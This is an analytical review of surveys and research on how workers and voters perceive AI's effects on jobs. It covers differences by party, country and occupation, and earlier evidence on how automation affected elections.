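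Exposure was converted into the predicted share of workers who use AI. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, job advertisements fell by a further 2.7%, and the monthly chance of a worker becoming unemployed, normally about 1.1%, rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Hartley and colleagues' estimates for job losses are too uncertain to support their claim that they can rule out anything close to the displacement people fear. Their range of uncertainty includes an increase in moves into unemployment of up to 0.37 percentage points a month, a third of the normal rate, in an occupation with 10 points more predicted AI use. Over two years, that would mean about 9 extra moves into unemployment for every 100 workers (24 × 0.37). The low count of AI layoffs and the flat unemployment claims in California are better evidence that few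 people have lost jobs to AI.

The finding on job advertisements depends on how one measures exposure to AI. When the researchers used a score from Anthropic, based largely on what people actually do with its AI, advertisements fell by 11% for every 10 points of predicted use, a clearly significant result. They give this little weight because companies that already need to cut costs may be the ones that push their staff to use AI. That objection is fair, but a score based on what AI could do may also miss where it is doing the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell mainly where people used AI to automate tasks.

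The data also stop well before the period workers were asked about. Those on advertisements end in February 2025 and those on job losses in November 2025, while the workers answering in March 2026 were looking ahead to 2028. Hartley and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether workers are misjudging AI or correctly forecasting losses that haven't happened yet. They also cite research in which people who thought they might be laid off changed how much they spent before losing anything, so the fear can affect the economy even if it is mistaken.

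### Why people who use AI are both more hopeful and more afraid

In the Federal Reserve's household survey of October 2025, a quarter of workers had used generative AI in their job in the previous month. Of these users, 48% agreed that having AI available would improve their career, and 22% worried that it would replace their job. Among all workers, both figures were 20%. Since a quarter of workers were users, about 11% of non-users must have expected AI to improve their career, and about 19% must have worried that it would replace their job.

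Users were more than four times as likely as non-users to be hopeful, and only slightly more likely to be worried. Hartley and colleagues found clearly greater fear among users. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the Federal Reserve asked about hope and worry separately, and a worker can agree with both statements. Using AI can give a worker reasons for both. A programmer may find that AI doubles what she can finish in a week, expect a promotion because of it, and still wonder how many programmers her employer will need.

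The form of the questions explains why the Federal Reserve found such a small difference in worry. Someone who raises her estimate of her own risk from 2% to 15% may still not agree that she is "worried", so an agree-or-disagree question can miss a change that a question about probability would record. Much of the difference between users and non-users in the Hartley survey may be of this kind, because users were less likely to think their job was almost completely safe.

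Workers with more education were more hopeful about AI. Among those with a graduate degree, 43% had used AI and 29% expected it to improve their career, compared with 10% and 12% of those who had not gone beyond high school. The share who were worried varied much less, from 17% to 23% across education levels. Workers under 30 were less likely to use AI than those aged 30 to 59, and more of them were worried (23%) than hopeful (19%).

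Hartley and colleagues think that people learn from using AI how much of their job it can do. Among users in the same broad occupation and with similar personal characteristics, those who used AI ten hours more a week rated the risk to their own job 3.2 points higher on average. Users with above-average fear were more likely to use it for programming or designing technology, while those with below-average fear were much more likely to use it for writing (48.5%, compared with 33.9%). A programmer who watches AI write working code has seen it do the central part of her job, while a lawyer who gets help with a draft still has to argue the case.

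Cause and effect could also run the other way. People who fear for their jobs may practise with AI to protect themselves, and employers may push it hardest on the staff they are thinking of cutting. Comparing occupations is less open to this objection, because a job's exposure score doesn't depend on how much the person doing it uses AI. Workers in more exposed occupations put their risk at 21% on average, and those in less exposed ones at 16%. We would expect a difference in this direction if people had some idea of how exposed they were, but it is small given how much the occupations differ in what AI can do.

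### Four countries compared

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. British and American workers thought AI was worse for society than for themselves, while Danes and Indians thought the reverse. Because the pattern differs between countries, human psychology in general is less likely to explain it.

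Jacobs measured personal threat by averaging four answers: how likely AI is to replace the respondent's job within ten years, how likely it is to change that job significantly, and how it will affect the quality and the number of jobs in the respondent's industry. He measured societal threat by averaging five answers about how AI will affect the quality of the country's jobs, the number of those jobs, the national economy, national politics and the country in general. Both scales run from 0 to 4.

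The two averages aren't strictly comparable. A worker who expects AI to change her job a great deal scores high on personal threat even if she looks forward to the change, whereas the societal measure has no item that counts welcome change as a threat. It would therefore be unwise to read much into the gap in any single country. The difference between countries is more informative, because people in all four answered the same questions.

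Danish workers feared being replaced less than workers in the other three countries did, so unusual anxiety about their own jobs doesn't explain their result. They were optimistic about AI's effect on the national economy, with positive expectations outnumbering negative ones by 24 points. As a possible explanation, Jacobs points to Denmark's system, which combines easy dismissal with generous support for people who lose their jobs. A Dane may reasonably think she could lose her job to AI without expecting it to do the country much harm. His data can't show that the welfare system is the reason, but the contrast with Britain and the United States suggests that the gap between personal and national expectations depends a good deal on what people think of their country.

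The Indian result needs more caution because Jacobs recruited respondents online, and they don't represent Indian workers in general. Of the Indian respondents, 77% had a university degree and 84% had white-collar jobs. Respondents who used AI at work saw a greater threat to their own job but a smaller threat to society than others did. Similarly, Americans who use AI have both more hope and more fear than those who don't.

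Across the four countries, 37% of workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years. White-collar workers were more likely to think so (40%) than manual and service workers (29%). But when Quinnipiac asked Americans about the country's jobs, white-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect fewer opportunities (71% and 73%).

### Optimism about oneself, and news about other people

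People tend to think misfortune is more likely to happen to others than to themselves. In a 1980 study, Neil Weinstein asked American students to compare their chances of various events with those of their classmates, and on average they rated themselves less likely to suffer the bad ones. People may judge the risks of AI the same way. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites research in which people knew that image-generating AI could displace workers but overlooked risks to themselves, such as legal trouble over copyright. This is weak evidence about what people expect for their own jobs, since the participants may not have known copyright law.

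Optimism of this kind is hard to prove. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn pointed out in 2011 that when a misfortune is uncommon, most people have a below-average risk of it. If AI threatens only three workers in ten, the other seven are right to say they are safer than average. Optimism also fits poorly with the Fox poll, where voters were about as negative about their own lives as about other people's, and with the results from Denmark and India. The average own-job risk of 20% doesn't show whether workers are optimistic in this sense, because they could overestimate their own risk and overestimate other people's even more.

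The political scientist Diana Mutz offered a different kind of explanation in *Impersonal Influence* (1998), arguing that people often keep what they know from their own lives apart from what they learn about the country from the media. A warehouse worker can read about layoffs at technology companies and conclude that AI is destroying jobs, without changing what he expects for his own job.

If Mutz is right, people in different jobs should give different answers about their own jobs but similar answers about the country, because they follow much the same news. The figures for white-collar and manual workers fit this well, although the national figures come from the US and the personal ones from four countries. The differences by age fit less well. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of people born between 1997 and 2008 expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 57% of those born before 1946.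 Younger people may follow different news, or they may be judging the country partly by what has happened to them and their friends.

Friends and colleagues don't fit neatly into either personal experience or the news, and through them a rare event can reach many people. If a share p of workers lose their jobs to AI, and a person knows n workers, the chance that she knows at least one who did is:

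1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The layoffs Goldman counted equal about one for every 800 workers. If those losses were spread randomly, someone who knows 200 workers would have a 22% chance of knowing at least one person who was laid off. Berkowitz mentions an August survey by Axios and Generation Lab in which more than a quarter of young adults said that they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Under the same assumptions, losses of only slightly more than one worker in 800 would produce that result, even if all the respondents were right about the cause, so it isn't evidence of enormous losses.

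The same arithmetic affects a question from Hartley and colleagues, who asked workers how likely it was that at least one of their coworkers would lose a job to AI within two years. A worker with 20 coworkers who thinks that everyone at her firm, including herself, has a 2% chance of losing their job to AI in that time should answer 33%. The gap between that answer and the 2% she gives for herself would look like optimism about herself, even though the two answers are consistent.

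## How far views of AI's economic effects divide by party

In July 2026, 53% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told Pew Research Center that they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Of the eight economic worries Pew asked about, only the stock market had a smaller gap between the parties. Democrats were about 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about the cost of healthcare, food and housing, and 28 points more likely to be very concerned about people being unable to find work.

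Party loyalty therefore seems to have barely affected Americans' worry about AI. But they have answered this question only while a Republican was president, and their answers to the older questions depend heavily on who is president.

### What a change of president does to a question

Pew Research Center asked about four of the same issues in September 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The table gives the percentage of each party's supporters who were very concerned. Each gap is the Democratic percentage minus the Republican one.

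| Issue | Rep. 2024 | Dem. 2024 | Gap 2024 | Rep. 2026 | Dem. 2026 | Gap 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and consumer prices | 85 | 64 | −21 | 55 | 75 | +20 |
| Housing costs | 72 | 66 | −6 | 52 | 73 | +21 |
| People unable to find work | 42 | 38 | −4 | 29 | 57 | +28 |
| The stock market | 31 | 17 | −14 | 18 | 17 | −1 |
| AI's role in the economy | – | – | – | 45 | 53 | +8 |

On all four older questions, Democrats became more concerned relative to Republicans once Donald Trump took office. A gap at any one time therefore combines a lasting difference between the parties, *b*, with the effect of having one's own side in or out of power, *e*:

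- Gap under a Republican president = b + e
- Gap under a Democratic president = b − e

For concern about finding work, b + e is 28 and b − e is −4, so b is 12 and e is 16. But the −4 comes from September 2024, which was an unusual month. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans in six of the seven polls with this question under Biden, and by an average of 5 points across all seven. Using that average instead of −4 reduces e to about 12. Democrats therefore usually worry more about finding work whichever party holds the presidency, but the gap is much larger under a Republican president.

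For AI there is only one equation, b + e = 8, which can't separate the president's effect (e) from the party difference that would exist without it (b). If the president has no effect (e = 0), b is 8, and Democrats would still be 8 points more concerned than Republicans under a Democratic president. If the effect is as large as it is for jobs (e = 12), b is −4, and Republicans would be 16 points more concerned than Democrats under a Democratic president. The July figures fit both cases equally well, and the next scheduled change of president is in January 2029.

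Some other questions about AI have already been asked under presidents of both parties. In 2021 and 2023, under Biden, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to say that AI's growing presence in daily life made them more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025, under Trump, the figures were 50% for Republicans and 51% for Democrats. The gap had moved by 16 points in the direction that party loyalty predicts, which makes e about 8. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* presents this as a convergence, and many reports welcomed it as a rare consensus, but the parties' levels of concern may be equal only temporarily, as the gap reverses.

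The timing complicates that interpretation. Between 2023 and 2025, concern fell 9 points among Republicans and rose 5 points among Democrats in Pew Research Center surveys, as one would expect from a change of president. But the largest change came earlier, when Democrats' concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, with Biden in office throughout. ChatGPT's release is a more likely cause of that rise than partisanship. AI also changed a great deal between 2023 and 2025, so an e of 8 is only a rough guide.

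Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports, from a February poll, that the parties have switched positions on whether the government can regulate AI effectively. This is less surprising, because people judge the government's competence partly by their view of the president.

By early October 2026, half of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, almost the same as in July, while concern about people unable to find work had risen from 44% to 48% (*Pew survey finds energy costs troubling more Americans as economic ratings fall* (2026)). Opinion on AI may still have shifted within the parties, since the total for jobs barely changed in the year to September 2025 while the parties moved in opposite directions. Concern about petrol and energy prices rose in both parties between July and October, from 49% to 65% among Republicans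 and from 68% to 81% among Democrats. Republicans were worried about those prices even with their own president in office, so people would probably also notice an economic effect of AI that was as plain as a petrol price, whichever party they supported.

### Who uses AI at work

Party could also be related to views of AI through people's jobs, since Democrats and Republicans tend to do different work and may see different effects of AI there. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, examined this using 34,749 responses from 17,369 people in Gallup's panel of American workers in 2024 and 2025. They assigned each independent to the party that person had most recently named and dropped people who had only ever called themselves independent, so their results leave out the least partisan workers.

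At the end of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI in their job at least a few times a week, up from 13.2% and 9.6% in spring 2024. The gap grew from 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points, although Republicans' use grew proportionally faster.

Bloom and Makridis then compared Democrats with Republicans who resembled them in particular ways. Each row below shows how much the two groups differed in frequent use over the whole period, comparing workers surveyed at the same time.

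| What the comparison holds constant | Democrats minus Republicans (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | +4.8 |
| Age and basic demographics | +4.1 |
| Education | +0.8 |
| Broad occupation | +1.6 |
| Industry | +2.3 |
| All of these together | −2.1 |

Education alone removes most of the gap, and the 0.8 points that remain are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The arithmetic is easy to check. In the sample, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a college degree, and graduates were 16.2 points more likely to be frequent users than people who had never been to college. Another 23% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had some college education, which added 5.3 points. The difference in education should therefore produce a gap of:

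0.162 × (57 − 30) + 0.053 × (23 − 30) ≈ 4.0 points

That accounts for the whole drop from 4.8 to 0.8. With the other factors held constant, Democrats were slightly less likely than Republicans to use AI often. Bloom and Makridis conclude that party is a proxy for education and type of work, and that ideology has little to do with who adopts AI.

Their evidence supports this conclusion about AI use, but whether people use AI is a poor guide to what they think of it. Many people use AI because their employer has bought it, and Democrats were about nine percentage points more likely to work somewhere that had introduced AI tools. Among people who used AI, Democrats were more likely to use it to generate ideas (49.7%, against 41.7% of Republicans), and Republicans were more likely to use it with customers (22.1%, against 14.5% of Democrats). A salesman whose software answers routine enquiries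 and an analyst whose software drafts her reports could reach different views about AI's effect on jobs for reasons unrelated to politics.

### Fear for one's own job

Gallup also asked these workers how likely it was that technology or AI would eliminate their job within five years. Job loss seemed somewhat or very likely to 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans. Bloom and Makridis's abstract mentions this as a party difference, but a 1-point gap could easily arise by chance (p = 0.36). The true figure could be anywhere from 1 point higher among Republicans to 3 points higher among Democrats.

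The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Half of employed Democrats were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, compared with 32% of Republicans, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

Differences in the industries and occupations in which each party's supporters work can explain only a little of the 18-point gap, although ScienceBlog suggests that the gap reflects them. In Bloom and Makridis's data, Democrats' occupations were more exposed to AI by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Exposure also makes little difference to how people see the risk to their own jobs, which was only 5 points higher in the more exposed occupations in Hartley and colleagues' survey.

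The wording probably explains more. A worker can worry about something she thinks is unlikely, and having hours cut is much less serious than losing a job. People asked whether they are worried may also report their general mood, including how they feel about the president, whereas people asked how likely something is have to think about their own work. The Annenberg survey is also more recent, and because only its employed respondents answered, the 18-point figure could easily be off by several points. Asking the same workers both questions would show how much of the difference comes from wording.

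Other evidence also suggests that party loyalty affects how people answer personal questions about AI. A 2025 poll by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago found that 38% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans thought AI would do more to hurt than help the US economy (EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*). When asked about themselves, 30% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans thought AI would do more to hurt than help. The party gap was 7 points on the personal question and 6 on the national one.

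### Beliefs about who gains and who loses

People who are equally worried about AI may disagree about what it will do. One might expect it to make goods cheaper but put clerks out of work, while another might expect companies to keep all the savings. In 2023, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues tried to map such beliefs by asking 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect things such as prices, product quality and the demand for workers' skills. *Public Opinion Quarterly* has since published their paper, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, under a slightly longer title.

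They analysed the answers with *latent class analysis*, a statistical method for finding groups that nobody has defined in advance. It assumes that each person belongs to one of a few hidden classes and that each class has its own probability of giving each answer. If π is a class's share of the population, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that its members give particular answers, then:

Probability of a set of answers = sum over all classes of (π × p₁ × p₂ × …)

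A computer finds the class sizes and probabilities that best fit everybody's answers. Suppose there are two classes of equal size. In the optimistic class, 80% expect AI to lower prices and 80% expect it to help workers. In the other, both figures are 20%. Someone who expects both benefits has a 94% chance of belonging to the optimistic class (0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04)). Someone who expects lower prices but harm to workers is equally likely to belong to either. If many people gave that mix of answers, a model with a third class would fit better.

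Borwein and her colleagues sorted people into four groups by their beliefs about AI. One group expects AI to work alongside employees and bring customers lower prices and better products. At the other extreme, a significant part of the public expects it to harm consumers and replace workers' skills. Dolan (2026) explains in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that the method groups people by the pattern of their answers, not by age, income or party. The researchers could therefore check afterwards whether the groups correlated with people's politics, and found that they did. People's beliefs about AI also predicted which policies they supported, and Borwein and her colleagues concluded that politicians could easily exploit the divisions.

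This is the best evidence that party sorting began early, because few people in 2023 had seen AI affect anybody's job. It is weaker evidence about opinion now, because the link between party and belief may since have weakened or even reversed. Pew Research Center's figures show that Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about AI in general in 2023, but that the gap had closed two years later. Latent class analysis also sorts people into types even when opinion shades gradually from hope to fear, so the four types may be less distinct than they sound.

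### Why polls from the same year disagree

Party gaps in 2026 polls have ranged from 1 to more than 20 percentage points. The table below gives the percentage of each group who chose the answer in the first column.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July | 85 | 84 |
| AI is at least somewhat beneficial for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July | 74 | 84 |
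| AI development is moving too fast | YouGov, May | 77 | 68 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March | 77 | 53 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September | 53 | 29 |

University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) calls AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue", partly because the parties see similar levels of risk. But its figure, about 85% in both parties, combines everyone who considers AI somewhat, mostly or very risky, so it can't show whether one party is much more alarmed than the other. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) counts only people who consider the risks very serious. Far fewer people do, and the parties differ by 24 points. Both results could be true of the same people, since the parties can agree that AI is risky but differ on how serious the risks are.

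Pew Research Center also counted only people who were "very concerned" and found a gap of 8 points, so a strict cut-off doesn't always produce a large gap. Pew asked about the economy, whereas YouGov asked about risks of every kind. YouGov also reports independents separately (45% of them considered the risks very serious), while Pew counts people who lean towards a party as supporters of that party. Leaners tend to be less partisan, so including them usually narrows the gap.

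In the Annenberg result, majorities of both parties want more regulation, which is unusual in American politics, but there is still a large gap of 24 points between them (77% and 53%). ScienceBlog gives these figures but carelessly writes that Democrats, independents and Republicans want more regulation "in roughly equal measure" and that the party gap "shrinks to almost nothing".

The polls are more consistent on the direction of opinion. In February, 45% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI's effect on the economy would be mostly negative and 16% mostly positive. Republicans were more hopeful than Democrats, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every party group. In May, 69% of independents told YouGov that AI development was too fast, about the same share as Republicans.

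Republicans are less consistently negative when asked about AI as a whole. In an NBC News poll of registered voters in March, reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026), 33% of Republicans were positive about AI and 33% were negative, while 26% of independents were positive and 48% negative. A month later, 53% of Republicans in the Fox News poll had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 43% of all voters.

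### What party leaders could change

These results support two accounts. The first is that party sorting has begun, with supporters of each party gradually adopting different positions on AI. Democrats are now more worried than Republicans on almost every question, often by a wide margin in the share who are most worried, and opinion has shifted since 2023 in the direction one would expect with Trump in office. The second is that views on AI still cut across party lines. Large numbers in both parties expect harm, workers of both parties rate the risk to their own jobs about equally, and the party gap on AI's role in the economy is less than a third of the gap on finding work.

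Both accounts are partly right, because the parties mostly agree on whether AI is a threat but increasingly differ on how serious it is. The claim that AI is *less* partisan than other economic issues is harder to defend, because it depends on comparing party gaps under one president. If a worry used to be more common among Republicans, the gap would be small under Trump even if party loyalty strongly affected it.

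How far views of AI divide by party now depends heavily on *cues*, the signals that politicians give their supporters about what to think, such as the Danish governing party's change of position on the budget deficit in 2010. On AI, the cues are still weak or mixed. Voters in the NBC News poll didn't think either party was handling AI policy well. ScienceBlog quotes Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying of the Annenberg survey that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

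The Annenberg survey gives some idea of how much naming politicians can divide answers by party. When people compared how Trump and Kamala Harris would handle various issues, the parties differed by 65 points on AI regulation. That was the smallest gap of any policy in the survey, but it was close to the gaps for immigration (75) and inflation (76). The same respondents differed by 24 points on whether the government had done too little about AI. The two questions cover different things, so the names don't account for all of the extra 41 points. Still, 24% thought Trump and Harris would do about equally well on AI, compared with 7% on immigration, so many people have not yet taken a side on AI.

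Politicians might also spread beliefs that their voters don't yet hold. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents, and finds systematic differences in how the two groups think AI will affect firms, consumers and workers. This suggests that leaders won't just repeat what the public already thinks, though local politicians have much less influence over opinion than a president or prime minister.

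Opinion on data centres shows how far cues from party leaders might move voters, and where their effect might stop. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) report in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* that 75% of Democratic voters disliked elected officials who support building data centres in their area. Among Republican voters, 44% disliked such officials and 14% liked them, which leaves about 42% with no strong feeling either way. A Republican leader who championed data centres could most easily win over that 42%. But if nobody in the 44% changed their mind, the leader would have to win over more than 30 of those 42 percentage points before Republicans who liked such officials outnumbered those who disliked them.

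## How judgements of the economy turn into votes and blame

*Retrospective voting* means judging a government by what happened while it was in office rather than by its promises. Morris Fiorina's *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981) is the standard account. The idea appeals to political scientists because voters need to know only whether life has got better or worse, without understanding interest rates or reading a party's programme. If they vote on that basis, a government that wants another term has a reason to make life better.

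For a change in the economy to affect votes, voters must notice it, hold someone responsible, and reward or punish that person's party at the next election. A deep recession usually affects votes because unemployment jumps, everybody hears about it, the president is the obvious person to blame, and there is another party to vote for.

AI's effects on jobs could fail to influence votes at any of these steps. The change may be small, or a mixture of gains and losses. Voters may not notice jobs that employers never create. Those who do notice may blame an employer or an AI company rather than the government. It is also hard to hold one party responsible, because young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen under presidents of both parties. And voters who do blame the government may see no better alternative, as in the NBC News poll where neither party was rated well on handling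 AI.

Voters can punish a government for AI's effects without knowing that AI was involved, as when a graduate who can't find work because of AI votes against the president's party. So AI could change election results even if nobody mentions it. But the new government would learn only that people were unhappy about jobs, which is little help in deciding what to do about AI.

### How far a job loss would move the vote

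A small model shows how much each step matters. Suppose a share *f* of voters always back their own party and split evenly between the government and the opposition. The other voters respond to jobs, but each one's impression is the true change in jobs plus a personal error. These errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. Those who think jobs have fallen vote against the government, and the rest vote for it. If the number of jobs hasn't changed, the errors split these voters evenly too, and the government gets 50% of the vote.

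Now suppose AI removes L% of jobs. The loss reaches a share *n* of the responsive voters, and a share *b* of those hold the government responsible. The others go on splitting evenly. Then:

Government's loss of vote share = (1 − f) × n × b × [Φ(L/σ) − 0.5]

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. If one job in a hundred is lost and σ is 2 percentage points, x is 0.5 and Φ(x) is 0.69, so 69% of the voters who have noticed think jobs have fallen, up from 50%. The table gives the result for different values of the other three numbers.

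| Always follow their party | Notice the loss | Blame the government | Government's loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 3.8 |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 1.9 |

These inputs are made up, but they show how much the effect depends on who notices the job losses and whom they blame. A loss of 1.66 million American jobs, about 1%, could lower a government's vote share by almost 4 points or by almost nothing. Even 1 point can matter, because it narrows the government's lead by 2 points when the votes go to the opposition. The 208,000 layoffs in Goldman Sachs's count would lower the government's share by only about 0.1 points on the assumptions in the second row.

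Personal errors tend to cancel out because some voters think the job market is better than it is and others think it is worse, so the total vote still responds to the truth. Errors that everyone shares shift the total vote. If cheap petrol leads all the responsive voters to judge the job market 1 point better than it is, the effect of losing 1% of jobs disappears. If alarming news leads them all to judge it 1 point worse, the loss in the first row grows from 3.8 points to 6.8.

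The model treats voters as sociotropic, meaning that they vote on their view of the national economy. If they voted only on their own finances, *n* would be little more than the share who had lost work themselves. The model also leaves out turnout, although a disappointed supporter may stay at home instead of switching sides.

### What robots did to earlier elections

Industrial robots provide the best evidence on how automation has affected votes so far. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, examined whether they helped Donald Trump win in 2016. Nobody counts robots town by town, so they estimated how many each of 722 American commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work) had gained between 2011 and 2015:

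Change in exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × national rise in its robots per 1,000 workers)

If carmakers employ 10% of an area's workers and add 8 robots per 1,000 workers, and no other industry adds any, the area's exposure rises by 0.8. That is about the average across the 3,108 counties in the data.

They then compared exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016. Before any adjustments, each extra robot per 1,000 workers was associated with an extra 2.0 percentage points for Trump. Adjusting for demographics, manufacturing, offshoring and Chinese imports reduced this to 1.2 points, and comparing only counties in the same state reduced it to 0.5.

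Companies might have installed robots in places that were already turning Republican for other reasons, so Frey and colleagues predicted each area's exposure from its 1980 industries, which no local event in the 2010s could have changed. Their preferred estimate was 1.3 points per extra robot, with a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 2.1. At average exposure, that is about 1.1 of the 5.9 points Republicans gained on average. An alternative estimate, based on robot adoption in Europe, was too imprecise to be useful in the strictest comparison.

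Their best-known claim, that Hillary Clinton would have won if the number of robots had hardly grown, is much weaker. In their calculations, cutting the growth by 95% flips Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania to Clinton, but Pennsylvania by only 0.01 points. Without Pennsylvania she has 258 electoral votes, short of the 270 she needed. If their estimate of the robots' effect were even 3% smaller, Trump would still have won. So it is reasonable to believe that robots moved votes towards Trump, but it is not at all clear that they decided the election.

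The county figures also can't show whether the people who switched had lost their own jobs to robots or were neighbours of those who had. Nor can they distinguish support for Trump's kind of politics from ordinary punishment of the party in power, because Democrats held the White House in 2016.

The size of the effect can be compared very roughly with the model. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each robot removed about 5.6 jobs. One more robot per 1,000 workers would then remove 0.56% of jobs and shift the vote by 1.3 points, or about 2.3 points for every 1% of jobs lost. That lies between the first two rows of the table, which is some evidence that the model isn't wildly wrong. However, robots also lowered wages, and the model ignores this.

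European data help to separate punishment of the government from support for radical parties because they cover many elections and different kinds of government. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016, using district results and individual voters' survey answers. Greater exposure to robots increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties. More exposed people also thought economic conditions were worse, were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and were less confident that they could influence politics. The paper presents these views as possible links between exposure to robots and votes. They match the middle steps of retrospective voting fairly well, though someone who has lost faith in democracy may want more than a change of government.

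A person's current job can hide their exposure to automation. Because of robots, a man who would once have worked in a car plant may now drive a taxi. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore estimated which occupations a person like him would probably have had before automation. They combined those probabilities with how easily machines can do each occupation and how fast the country was adopting robots. More exposed people again gave more support to the radical right, even after adjusting for nativism, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status, and globalization. Those adjustments may be too strict, because losing a good job could itself make a person more nativist.

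### Whether AI would have the same effect

Gallego and Kurer (2022) concluded in their review, *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, that workers in routine jobs had lost most from recent technology and disproportionately supported populist parties. But technology had also created a large group of winners, who tended to support the status quo. Researchers understood less about how risk at work turns into political demands.

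AI may create different winners and losers than robots did. Robots mainly replaced men without degrees, whereas the occupations most exposed to AI include software development and other graduate work. In Jacobs's survey of four countries, white-collar workers were more likely than manual workers to expect AI to replace them.

Evidence on office technology is therefore more relevant than evidence on robots. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, by Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, focuses on the many skilled workers who had gained a little each year, rather than on the left-behind or technology billionaires. It follows individual British workers over time and compares changes in their employment, pay and politics with how quickly their industries digitalized. British Politics and Policy at LSE's summary, *Workers exposed to digitalization become more supportive of the Conservatives* (2022), reports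 that workers with little or moderate education faced more unemployment and lower wages as their workplaces digitalized, while highly educated workers did well because the technology complemented their work. Overall, exposed workers moved towards the Conservatives and towards whichever party was in government.

If graduates supported governments because computers made them better off, they may turn against governments when AI makes them worse off, but it is much less certain which party would gain. Robots hurt people who were already open to the radical right, whereas an unemployed programmer may prefer a party that promises to regulate or tax AI companies.

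Geography could also weaken the effect in American presidential elections. Robots were common in Michigan, which was almost evenly divided in 2016. The clearest local rise in unemployment claims from AI-exposed occupations has been in the San Francisco Bay Area, and neither party expects California to change hands. Age could weaken the effect too, since AI's effects so far seem to fall mostly on people in their early twenties, who vote less than older people. But their parents, who are more likely to vote, may be just as angry.

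### Blaming trade and immigration

When people do look for someone to blame, they may choose wrongly. In *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), Nicole Wu argued that American workers threatened by automation tend to blame foreigners. Immigrants and foreign workers are an easy target for politicians, who can promise a wall or a tariff but rarely want to campaign against machines that most voters like.

Wu matched 2,652 people's descriptions of their work in the 2016 American National Election Studies to occupations, and scored each occupation from 0 to 1 for how likely computers were to take it over. People in higher-scoring occupations were more opposed to immigration and free-trade agreements, after adjusting for education, income, party, nationalism and other factors. They were not clearly more opposed to offshoring, but 70% of the sample already wanted the government to discourage it, which left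 little room for a difference.

People in risky jobs might dislike trade because imports threaten their jobs too. Wu therefore repeated the analysis for people such as teachers, firefighters and waiters, whose work can't move abroad. The link between job risk and opposition to trade was at least as strong among them. This is her best evidence, but it doesn't quite show misplaced blame. The survey asked which policies people wanted, not what they thought had caused their troubles, and a waiter may oppose imports because the local factory has closed and its workers no longer eat out. The risk score is also a forecast, so many people with high scores had lost nothing yet.

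How often people mention technology depends on how they are asked. In Wu's data, only three of 3,650 answers to an open question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. But in a 2014 survey cited by Frey and colleagues, which gave respondents a list of possible reasons, 35% of unemployed Americans aged 25 to 54 said that technology replacing jobs was one reason they weren't working, slightly more than the 32% who named jobs going overseas. People seem to accept technology as an explanation when someone suggests it, but rarely think of it themselves.

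Telling people the facts may not be enough to correct misplaced blame. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies by Baobao Zhang that tested this. People who read that automation was a far greater threat to jobs than trade or immigration were no less hostile to either. They may have had other reasons for their views, in which case correcting one belief about jobs wouldn't be enough to change those views.

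Politicians also have reasons to blame job losses on foreign causes. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), Yotam Margalit found that American voters punished the president more for local jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. A challenger may therefore gain more by presenting a layoff as offshoring than as automation. *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that technology has been less politicized than other economic shocks, but that parties have growing incentives to claim the issue.

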